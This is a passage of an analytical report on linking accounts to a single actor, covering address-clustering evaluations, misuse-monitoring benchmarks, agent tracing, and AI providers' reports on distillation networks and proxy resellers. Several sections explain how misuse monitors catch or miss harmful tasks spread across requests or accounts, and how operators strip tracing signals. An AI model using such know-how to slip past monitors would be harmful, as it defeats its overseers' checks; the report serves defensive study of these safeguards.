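Scored on reported addresses alone, the rule has a precision of 100%, because it never groups addresses from different services. It finds 3,580 of the 5,040 pairs of addresses that belong to the same service, so recall is 71%. North supplies 4,950 of the 5,040 pairs, so recall depends almost entirely on how well the rule does on North. Without North, recall would be 10 out of 90, or 11%.

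The clustering performs much worse when the full clusters are scored. South's main cluster contains 95 addresses that South didn't report, and the first score excluded all of them. If each service counts equally, average precision is 33% and average recall is 48%. Other metrics would give different numbers, but any metric that includes the unreported addresses and limits North's weight will show poor performance.

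Müller and colleagues found both effects in their data. The good result on reported addresses came from one large service and did not account for unlabelled addresses that the rule had added to the clusters. The rule often recovered only part of a service or placed it inside a larger cluster.

Finding no mergers between reporting services is limited evidence that the clustering avoids false merges, because the test can detect a false merge only if both parties are reporting services. If reporting services held 2% of all addresses and false merges happened at random, the test would miss about 98% of the false merges involving a reporting service.

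The precision of 0.36 may understate the rule's accuracy. If a company left some of its old addresses off its list, correct groupings of those addresses would have been counted as errors. Incomplete lists would not explain the low recall, though, since the rule failed to group many of the addresses that the companies did report.

The way the rule works suggests one possible reason why it failed almost completely for some services. If a company moves each customer's deposit in a separate transaction with one input, the rule has no addresses to link. Harrigan and Fretter had already noticed in 2016 that the exchange Coinbase did not form a super-cluster covering all its dealings with customers, and was therefore missing from many blockchain analyses.

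Second, a small company may operate through a larger one, as Changelly may have done through HitBTC. If the larger company spends the small one's coins together with those of its other clients, the small company's addresses become a tiny part of a huge cluster.

The recall of 71% doesn't confirm Nick's average of about 69%, although the two are close, because Nick gave every wallet equal weight and the 71% depends mainly on one large company. The lists also come from regulated businesses, so these scores don't measure how well the rule works for individuals or for criminals who are trying to hide.

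### Scoring links between accounts

An AI provider that tested its own account links could easily produce a flattering score. This has happened in research on software developers, who often appear under several names and email addresses. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) describes an earlier map of developer identities with a recall of 100% and a precision of 94.9%. The evaluation left out a giant cluster of wrongly merged people, and the paper calls the precision figure an artefact of not counting those false merges.

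According to *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code*, evaluations can hide false merges by using carefully chosen samples that leave out the giant cluster, reporting only recall (which false merges don't reduce), or sampling pairs in a way that gives the giant cluster too little weight. A provider might leave out the giant cluster unintentionally if it tested its method only on small cases that investigators had finished reviewing.

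Counting pairs gives large networks more weight, so a provider could calculate its scores with and without the largest one, as in the example of North. It could also give each actor one score and look at the worst results as well as the average. An average recall of 50% could mean that the method finds half of every actor's accounts, or that it finds all the accounts of half the actors and none of the others', and these problems call for different remedies.

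Unlabelled accounts need investigation before anyone can score them. If a provider has confirmed that 50 accounts in a cluster of 200 belong to one fraudster, scoring only those 50 gives a precision of 100%. The other 150 are unchecked, so the share of the cluster that belongs to the fraudster could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

The provider could investigate 30 of the 150 accounts, chosen at random. If 12 belonged to other people, it would estimate that about 60 of the 150 did, though with a sample that small the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 85. Even 35 would be a strong reason not to ban the whole cluster. The sample has to be random because reviewers who start with the most suspicious accounts will underestimate how many belong to innocent people.

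The investigations also need evidence that the linking method did not use. If a shared payment card put an account in the cluster, finding the same card again can't confirm that the account belongs there. Past bans are unreliable as ground truth for a similar reason. If a provider banned accounts because its method had linked them, counting those bans as proof of a shared controller would give the method a high score even if the links were wrong.

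Organisations' declarations of their own accounts avoid this circularity, much like the reports from European services. Researchers could use the declarations to measure how often a method misses links between a cooperative customer's accounts. But such customers have no reason to hide the links, so the method would probably miss more links between the accounts of someone who did.

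## Experiments on linking accounts and monitoring misuse across them

No public benchmark seems to measure how well a method links AI accounts to one actor. One obstacle, according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is that public datasets don't reliably show which accounts belong to the same actor. Providers have better data but keep it private. The available evidence is therefore indirect. Some experiments measure what a provider could detect if it already knew which requests came from one user. Others trace an agent's activity to a single account, or link accounts on social media.

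Benchmarks exist for the related task of detecting harmful traffic. For example, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) evaluates monitors, which are separate classifiers that read a model's inputs and outputs and can block them. But a monitor can recognise a harmful request without identifying any of the sender's other accounts.

### What a user's history adds

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (also known as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured what a provider gains by judging a user's requests together when harmful tasks are spread over requests that look harmless individually. They counted requests as harmful if they were derived from questions that safety-trained models refuse, and as safe if they were derived from questions that those models answer.

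The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful case above a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard is a safety classifier made by Meta, and Llama 3 70B is a larger general-purpose model.

| Detector | Judging single requests | Judging a user's history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.60 | not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on similar examples | 0.76 | 0.79 |
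| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The system scores each request in a user's history separately and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious. A model then reviews those together and classifies the user as harmful or not. The simulated users each sent 10 to 400 requests. History helped the larger model much more than the small classifier, probably because the larger model is better at connecting separate requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites a similar result by Hills and colleagues on a coding agent that spread a covert task over several code changes. A monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught the task, but monitors that were only shown more history missed it.

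When Brown and colleagues set their history-based system to catch 90% of harmful users, only 13 to 19% of the users it flagged were harmful. The paper calls the other 81 to 87% a "false positive rate", but it is a false discovery rate. Precision for single requests was much lower, falling to 0.4% when one request in 400 was harmful. That comparison overstates the advantage of the history-based system, because one figure appears to count requests and the other to count users, and harmful users were much more common in the test than harmful requests.

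These results also come from tests in which each user's requests were already grouped correctly, because the defence assumes a stable identifier. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined adversary could use several accounts, but argue that extra accounts require money and effort and may leave detectable anomalies. They also note that Anthropic countered an espionage campaign partly by banning accounts, although Anthropic did not specify how the campaign divided its work among them.

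If the provider fails to link one actor's accounts, the monitor gets only part of the actor's history. A false merge can do worse by creating evidence against innocent people. Suppose 15 biology students, none with a worrying history, have each sent two requests that look slightly suspicious. If the provider wrongly treats them as one user, their 30 requests fill all 30 places in the system's memory and look like the history of one person who keeps asking suspicious questions. An investigator might then take the model's verdict as confirmation that the link was right. A reseller's account can produce the same effect without any linking error, because it carries many people's requests.

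### Grouping requests without grouping people

A monitor can also look for related activity across accounts without deciding who controls them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a follow-up with the same first author, describes a system that clusters transcripts from different accounts. It sends only the rare suspicious clusters to a language model, which reads the transcripts in each cluster together. The system caught more distributed misuse than a comparable standard monitor, caught it earlier, and added almost no delay to most traffic. An attacker who works hard enough can still hide evidence and complete part of a task, according to the paper.

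A cluster of this kind is evidence of related content, so at most it supports the claim that the accounts serve the same campaign. Students working on the same assignment could also form one. But a provider that only wants to stop a harmful task may not need to know how many people sent the requests, because it can refuse the ones that complete the task either way.

Both kinds of monitor have to store and search people's past requests. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which proposes another monitor of this type, lists consent, data retention and access control among the obstacles to using it. The paper also states that the monitor would miss some of a person's activity when it is spread over several accounts or providers.

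### Tracing an agent to its account

Chocron and colleagues measured how reliably a provider can find the right session using their tracing method, in which an investigator plants signals for an agent to read. If the agent's operator isn't trying to hide, one unusual reference code is enough, and the search recovered every code the researchers placed in a conversation. Codes are less reliable when software rewrites or summarises the text before it reaches the model, so the researchers also tested the combinations of ordinary properties described earlier.

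The researchers defined 30 such properties for conversations. The investigator secretly picks five, which allows 142,506 combinations. A session counts as a match if the provider's detector finds at least three of the five. The researchers ran similar tests on web pages and on an agent that solved hacking challenges, where a match needed four of the five.

| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found when the operator tries to remove the signals | Unmarked sessions that matched anyway |
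|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The provider has to search every session in the period, so even a 1.5% error rate can produce many false matches. If 10,000 conversations were active, about 150 unrelated ones would match along with the right one. Chocron and colleagues therefore have the provider produce a ranked list for people to review. A stricter version for conversations requires six of nine properties. It reduces false matches to 0.2%, or about 20 in this example, but finds only 79% of the marked conversations.

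Repeating the trace with newly chosen properties might work better. If errors in the two traces were independent, only about two of the 10,000 conversations would match both times by chance. The errors wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a long conversation with varied content is more likely to match any combination of properties.

Busy accounts are also more likely to match by accident. If each conversation has an independent 1.5% chance of a false match, an account with 100 active conversations has a 78% chance of at least one. Resellers would therefore often appear on the list even when they had no connection to the agent.

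The error rates come from artificial conditions, including conversations written by a language model. The false-match rate for hacking challenges is based on only 150 sessions, so one more false match would have raised it by 0.7 percentage points. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the signals easier to detect.

Even a correct trace identifies only the account. If the agent's requests came through a reseller, that account belongs to the reseller, and finding the customer would require the reseller's records.

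Tracing could still help a provider test its linking method. Suppose investigators trace several agents running the same scam to three accounts. That is evidence that the accounts serve one campaign, obtained without using payment cards, devices or network addresses. The provider can then check whether a method based on those signals had already linked the accounts.

### Accounts that act in step

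Social networks dealt with coordinated accounts long before AI providers did. In 2014, Cao and colleagues described SynchroTrap, a system that grouped accounts when they repeatedly took similar actions at around the same time, such as liking the same pages. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it uncovered more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns. Its recall can't be calculated from those totals because nobody knew how many such accounts existed.

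SynchroTrap relied on repetition to rule out coincidence. Two strangers may like the same page in the same hour once, but they are unlikely to keep doing so for weeks. This reasoning is much weaker for API traffic because a lot of it comes from scheduled software. Two unrelated companies that each process their invoices at midnight will send requests at the same time every night, and more data will make their accounts look more strongly linked.

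An API request also has no public target like a Facebook page, so the nearest equivalent is probably its content. If twenty accounts repeatedly ask about the same unpublished document within minutes of each other, that is hard to explain by similar schedules alone. Even then, the accounts may have different controllers. The groups SynchroTrap looked for could include real users' hijacked accounts, so synchronized activity was evidence of a common campaign but not of common ownership.

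### Writing style and social ties

In *User Identity Linkage in Social Media Using Linguistic and Social Interaction Features*, Chatzakou, Soler-Company and colleagues (2023) tried to link Twitter accounts that belong to the same person. Their first dataset had 600,000 English tweets from 312,000 users related to GamerGate, a controversy over video games that led to widespread harassment. Their second had 65,000 mostly Arabic tweets from 35,000 users, gathered with terrorism-related keywords.

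The researchers had no list of people with several accounts, so they simulated them. In the main test, they took 200 users and randomly divided each user's tweets between two artificial accounts. They then added 1,800 pairs made from different users to these 200 linked pairs. The best models reached an AUC of 0.995 in both languages, with precision and recall of about 97 to 98%.

The precision and recall are less impressive than they look, because they appear to be averages over linked and unlinked pairs, weighted by the number of each. By that measure, a model that called every pair unlinked would have a recall of 90% without finding any links. The researchers also compared the 200 linked pairs with 39,800 unlinked ones, where such a model would have a recall of 99.5%. In the English version of that test, the AUC fell to 0.873, which means that on average about 5,000 unlinked pairs looked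 more alike than a given linked pair did.

Chatzakou and colleagues measured writing style through features such as punctuation, word length and sentence structure. In the main test, style alone gave an AUC of 0.984 in English and 0.987 in Arabic. Features based on whom people mentioned, replied to and retweeted did as well in English (0.985) but worse in Arabic (0.943). Dividing one person's tweets at random probably inflates all these scores, since both halves cover the same period and often the same conversations. Someone who opens a second account, though, may use it to talk to different people about different things.

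AI accounts rarely interact, so the social features have no direct counterpart at a provider. Writing style has a counterpart only where a person typed the text. The coding tools described earlier begin with at least 1,559 tokens of fixed instructions. If a user adds a 50-token request, about 97% of the text comes from the tool, and a style comparison would mostly identify the tool.

A provider could remove the known template first, but the remaining text may have more than one author. A program that submits invoices sends the words of hundreds of suppliers, and a relay sends those of all its customers. People also ask language models to draft their prompts, so prompts from two strangers may share a model's style. The method suits chat accounts better, because one person usually types the messages, but a few short questions may not contain enough text to compare.

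### Recognising people by what they write about

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, relied more on the content of people's posts than on their writing style. Their system uses a language model to summarise the personal details in someone's posts, such as their job, location and interests. It then searches a pool of other profiles for similar summaries, has a model choose the best candidate, and gives an answer only if its confidence is high enough.

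They tested this on three tasks. The first matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. The second divided Reddit users' comments on films by discussion group. The third divided Reddit users' comments by date, with a one-year gap between the halves. The table shows how many people the system identified when 99% of its answers were right.

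| Task | People to identify | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Reddit film groups | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| Reddit before and after a gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third |

An older method that compares structured data, such as film ratings, identified almost nobody at that precision. When the researchers accepted 90% precision, the system's recall rose to about 55% on the first task and 8.5% on the second. On the film task at 90% precision, recall ranged from 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both halves to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

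Recall fell only gradually as the pool of candidates grew. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate from their results on up to 10,000 candidates in the third task that the system would find about 35% of people among a million candidates at 90% precision, though they warn of a large margin of error.

In all three tests, everyone had a match in the pool, whereas most of a provider's customers have no second account. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system would still achieve 9% recall at 90% precision.

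That estimate depends on an error rate too low for their test to measure. Among ten million people, 1,000 would have a match, and the system would find 90 of them. To keep precision at 90%, it could wrongly match only ten of the nearly ten million people without a match, or about one in a million. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 such people. If the real error rate were one in 5,000, a test of that size would show no errors more than a third of the time. The system would then wrongly match about 2,000 people, and precision would be about 4%.

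Conversations with AI can contain enough detail to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues also used an agent with web search on transcripts of scientists whom an AI had interviewed about their work. As far as the researchers could check by hand, the agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who discussed past research, misidentified two and gave no answer for the rest. Linking accounts requires less, since a provider only has to recognise the same person across accounts and doesn't need their name.

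The method would work poorly on much API traffic. Lermen and colleagues removed bots and generic comments from their third test, but a provider has to handle accounts that send little else. They argue that their rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary online profiles, but it may not carry over to business accounts. Ten employees of a small company could all mention the same unreleased product, clients and city, and the system could easily mistake them for one person. With a relay account, the summary would mix many customers' details into a profile of someone who doesn't exist. To avoid this, a provider would have to summarise each conversation separately, and many conversations are too short to contain ten distinctive details.

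### Designing a direct test

A provider could adapt these experiments to its own records by taking accounts that it knows each have one controller, splitting each account's history into two artificial accounts, and checking whether its method links them. Leaving a gap in time between the halves, as in the Reddit test, would make the test harder and more realistic than splitting the history at random.

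The choice of unlinked accounts matters just as much, because a method can score well by recognising templates if all the other customers in the test use different software. The provider should therefore include strangers who use the same coding tool, colleagues who work on one project, and separate customers of one reseller. Sun and colleagues similarly recommend testing monitors on innocent users who ask for the same things as attackers.

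Like a test on accounts that customers declare themselves, such a test would probably overstate recall for determined abusers. Its estimate of false merges could be more trustworthy, because the innocent customers in the test would resemble those a real investigation might wrongly link.

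## What AI providers have reported about networks of accounts

Some AI providers report on networks of accounts that they have found and banned, but none seems to have published a direct test of its linking method. Unlike the experiments, these reports describe real adversaries who were trying to hide. However, the providers choose which cases to publish. They also keep the records private, so readers learn what a provider concluded and what kinds of evidence it used, but can't repeat the analysis.

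### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Their roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with the model, or just under 700 per account. Anthropic says it identified the companies through correlated network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The table lists the more specific evidence.

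| Company | Exchanges | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of use, plus metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure, plus timing that matched the company's public product plans |

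Anthropic interpreted the synchronised traffic in the DeepSeek case as "load balancing", or spreading work over many accounts. A reseller's software could do the same with its customers' requests, and a reseller might also pay for many accounts with one card. The payments and timing therefore show at least a common intermediary, while the metadata connects the requests to DeepSeek's researchers. Together, the evidence supports the claim that the accounts served a DeepSeek campaign, but not that DeepSeek opened or managed them.

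When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A shared reaction to an unexpected event is usually better evidence of a single actor than a shared daily schedule. But many unrelated customers also try a new model on its first day, and Anthropic doesn't say how quickly its other heavy users switched.

The figure of 24,000 accounts is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts but gives no separate numbers for the other two companies. It doesn't say whether the 24,000 include the more than 20,000 accounts that the proxy network managed. If they do, more than four-fifths of the accounts belonged to one reseller.

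Anthropic published one sample prompt, which approximates the ones its investigators saw. In it, the user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, and many honest customers could have written something similar. The prompts were suspicious because variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, according to Anthropic's counts, which outsiders can't check.

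### Alibaba's two pools of accounts

In September 2026, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed the largest to operators affiliated with Alibaba and counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times as many as in the three earlier campaigns combined.

Alibaba reached Claude mainly through two pools of fraudulent accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, whose operators hid their identities with home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and from Xiaomi, an electronics company that develops AI models.

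After Anthropic banned one pool, the same campaign soon continued in another, which is good evidence that one customer was behind the Alibaba traffic in both. It doesn't show that both pools had the same operator, because a customer who loses one supplier can go to another. Anthropic doesn't explain how it recognised the campaign after the accounts had changed.

It would be wrong to treat every account in the second pool as Alibaba's, because the pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Suppose one account carried requests from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and another carried requests from Alibaba and Xiaomi. If an analyst assumed that each account belonged to one actor, union-find would join the three competitors into a single cluster, along with any other accounts already linked to one of them. Xiaomi's own campaign in March and April used more than 1,500 accounts, so the mistake could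 merge thousands of accounts.

Anthropic drew a more modest conclusion, that different organisations often use the same proxy networks. A provider can therefore ban accounts based on evidence about the accounts, but it needs evidence about the requests to name the company behind them. Anthropic counted exchanges for each company, which is the right unit when companies share a pool of accounts. It didn't publish how it divided the traffic among companies, so outsiders can't tell whether it counted some of DeepSeek's requests as Alibaba's.

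A proxy service can also belong to one of the companies that use it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up such a service through a shell company, apparently to collect other people's exchanges with American models. Anthropic points out that the service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's or any other Chinese models. An independent reseller in China might make the same choice, because its customers can already get Chinese models easily. The choice of products is therefore weak evidence of who owns the service, and Anthropic published no other evidence.

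### Busy accounts and quiet ones

These networks also used their accounts differently, according to Anthropic's figures. The averages in this table cover the periods for which Anthropic gave the number of both accounts and exchanges, which for Alibaba is the busiest day.

| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 850 |
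| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

An ordinary user could easily send six requests a day. A limit on each account's volume might have caught Alibaba and Zhipu, but it would probably have missed most of Moonshot's accounts.

Moonshot's requests would also have looked varied, because many came from users of its Kimi model. Moonshot forwarded these requests through a proxy network. DeepSeek also forwarded some of its customers' requests. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved sessions to Claude to produce training data, not to answer those users.

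The sessions these companies sent contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. An investigator who attributed the accounts to those people would have accused users who did not know their text had gone to Claude. In one case, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, who believed they were using Kimi, revealed internal code and working passwords. Those details identify the engineer's employer, but the engineer had no part in the distillation.

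Linking accounts can also fail to reveal who benefits from distillation. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The accounts belonged to the vendors' sources, so even linking all of them correctly would not have led to SenseTime. Anthropic may have found out because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software.

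### Stolen keys and throwaway organisations

When an attacker uses stolen keys, the linked accounts may belong to victims. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report attacked European political parties, media and other organisations for a month, using only stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between keys, so the harmful requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, who may have had nothing in common except that each had exposed a key. The evidence supports linking the campaign's requests to each other, but not linking the accounts that paid for them.

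Investigators may instead be able to link keys by following an unfinished task from one key to the next, much as they would follow a peel chain on Bitcoin. One Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from an AI vendor and switched from their own keys to the stolen ones while continuing to attack the vendor and other targets. An analyst who links keys this way assumes that whoever continues the task also started it.

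That assumption fails when colleagues hand work to each other. Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose several operators kept shared records so that a new session could continue where an earlier one had stopped. Continuity between those sessions is evidence that they belong to one campaign, but not that one person ran them all.

The dating-app case is a closer example of common control. A studio based in China built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play fictional people while telling users that everyone on the service was human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people. Individual conversations looked like ordinary role-play, so the deception could be seen only by looking at the wider operation.

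Anthropic banned what it calls a "fleet of throwaway organizations", along with accounts that the studio's employees held directly. It doesn't say how many of either it banned. Most of the accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says it often shuts down such accounts through broader checks for account abuse. Some of the bans may therefore not have depended on linking the accounts to the studio.

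An employee who tests a dating app from a personal account during the day may use the same account for private projects in the evening. The ban may still be justified, but the employer does not control everything in that account.

Anthropic published more evidence here than for most of the distillation campaigns. It listed the studio's web domains, several of its app names and an address its traffic passed through. Outside researchers could use these details to check whether the apps belong together, but not which Claude accounts belonged to the studio.

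### From banned accounts to a named organisation

Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy activity to a specific organisation "instead of banning proxy accounts individually". According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, replacement accounts appeared within hours of the bans Anthropic described in February. Investigators who know which organisation is behind a campaign can look for its other accounts and recognise it when it returns.

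This policy also raises the cost of a mistake, because one wrong link to the organisation can lead to bans for hundreds of customers.

Even this approach may not keep an operator out, as Anthropic found with a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had connected with the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users also continued to reach Claude through partner services that did not retain their requests.

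Anthropic evidently recognised the operator after the return, so some of its links survived a complete change of accounts. But it can only report the returns it noticed. If another banned operator came back and kept a lower profile, the ban would look successful.

In another case, the investigators had to divide one account's activity among several people. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it to write a grant application for virus research in about an hour, so the account might have looked like a scientist's. The reseller logged in through proxies that an already banned group of accounts had used. This was evidence about the reseller, but the investigators could tell what each customer was doing only from the requests.

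### When similar operations stay separate

Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide whether similar operations were connected. Anthropic found several groups of criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion. The groups seemed to have their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they were "part of the same overall operation".

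*"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that were used to create comments and cartoons criticising American technology policy. OpenAI found content that overlapped with another operation's but considered this insufficient to connect the two.

Both decisions may be right, because Anthropic claims only a common operation, which can include affiliates who work independently. But criminals who steal data for ransom often have similar methods and aims, so the similarity would need to be unusually specific to support that claim, and Anthropic's published description doesn't establish that it was. OpenAI's decision is a false split if the two campaigns had one sponsor, though a later investigation could still join them.

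The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers accounts that prepared fraudulent applications for remote jobs. The accounts' behaviour was consistent with schemes that others had publicly linked to North Korea, but OpenAI couldn't determine the users' locations or nationalities. It suggested that some of the users may have been contractors for a core group. If so, different people could control accounts used in the same campaign.

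### A pattern shared by 15,000 users

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger group in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It first saw a small amount of activity at the start of July. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports for the news site CyberScoop that OpenAI observed 16,000 prompts fitting one suspicious pattern, from 4,000 users, on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, there were 15,000 such users.

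The 4,000 users sent an average of four matching prompts each over two days. This is even less activity per account than in Moonshot's network on Claude, so OpenAI probably found the campaign through the distinctive pattern of its prompts.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson's article doesn't give the size of the core. If the core had 1,500 users, nine out of ten of the suspicious users would have no stated connection to Moonshot. Some might be customers of the same proxy service, and others might have learned the technique independently. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so at least one other group had found it.

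OpenAI could ban an account for the prompts sent from it, without first deciding who the remaining users were or relying on a link to any other account. This is safer than banning an account because it is linked to others, at least if few honest users would send such prompts.

According to Johnson, OpenAI gave no technical evidence or reasoning for linking the core cluster to Moonshot and declined to provide more information "for security reasons". The concern is reasonable, since a detailed explanation would help the operators avoid leaving the same signals next time. But without one, readers have to take OpenAI's word for the link and can't judge how strong it is.

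Anthropic has reported two campaigns by Moonshot, and the NSA, CISA and FBI also accuse the company. OpenAI had told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek used third-party services to hide where its accounts came from, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. These accusations show that such campaigns are plausible, but not that this cluster belonged to Moonshot.

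The companies' accusations may not be independent of each other, because the companies share information. If one company identifies a network address as Moonshot's and another then finds that address in its own logs, both may accuse Moonshot based only on the first company's judgment.

### Replies from the accused

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American allegations on 9 September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Johnson asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's claims, but the article contains no reply. None of the accused companies seems to have published a detailed answer to the claims about particular accounts.

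Their silence is weak evidence either way. A company that distilled the models has an obvious reason not to discuss it. But an innocent company could only deny the accusation in general. It couldn't show that a particular account belonged to someone else, because the reports don't identify the accounts.

### Comparing records across providers

The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). It recommends three immediate measures: improving detection, subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, and sharing information to compare activity across providers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

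Such a comparison could help when one actor uses several companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations and other companies' models to suggest replies and create images. Zhipu distilled another American company's model and used Claude to grade the answers. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI described an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts for video models that seemed to belong to other companies.

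AI companies already share some information with each other. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. In the dating-app case, it told the other companies how the studio had used their models. OpenAI shared details of its July campaign with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. This cooperation is limited partly because companies are unsure how much they may share under antitrust guidance, according to The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, which cites people familiar with the discussions.

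Sharing can also spread mistakes. For example, one provider might list a server's address as Moonshot's when the server belongs to a reseller with 500 customers. A second provider that trusts the list could ban all 500, even if Moonshot never used that reseller to reach the second provider's models. Indicators would be safer to share with the claim each one supports, such as "a reseller that Moonshot used in July".

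The advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These are signs of resale or intensive use, but they don't show that one actor controls several accounts. A start-up could show all three on the day it launches a successful product.

At least one of the advisory's claims conflicts with the public record. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. The advisory may only have the dates wrong. Readers can catch this mistake because release dates are public, but they have no similar way to check claims about accounts.

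### Customers of unofficial resellers

The audit by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of who else uses these resellers. Among research papers from two major AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects whose published code called language models through an API, and 21 of these (23%) used at least one unofficial reseller. Researchers who publish their code aren't typical of all customers, but they are a large group with no apparent connection to distillation.

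A reseller's customer records may not solve this problem, because they may not match the provider's logs. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three resellers with a method that recognises models by their answers. Eleven failed the test, and three more differed substantially from the official version. A customer who paid for GPT-5, for example, may have been using another model and would then not appear in OpenAI's records.

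Anthropic found a group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also installed software that stole customers' Anthropic login details, which it then sold to other resellers. A customer's legitimate Anthropic account could therefore later turn up in a proxy network, and banning it would punish someone the group had already defrauded.

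The market also changes quickly. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote their paper. A provider that keeps a list of reseller accounts needs to record when each entry was valid, because someone else may control an account after the reseller closes or sells its business.

### What a false-positive rate of 0.1% measures

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presented early evidence that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers obtained by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning text distillers extracted.

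Better account linking may explain little of this drop. Anthropic also changed what its models reveal and how it screens requests, and those changes can work even if it never learns which accounts belong together. The figures describe distillers that Anthropic has recognised, so if it missed a network both before and after the change, that network's data would presumably appear in neither total.

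*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after an attack began. Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' paid traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. On some models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier context of a conversation. This is a form of the newcomer's dues, because honest new customers face the restriction too.

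The article also reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the classifiers that block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. This rate does not cover decisions to link or ban accounts. Suppose the classifier correctly flags a request from one account, and investigators then ban 300 other accounts that use the same proxy. If 40 of those accounts belong to unrelated customers, more than 13% of the additional bans are wrong, but the classifier's false-positive rate does not change.

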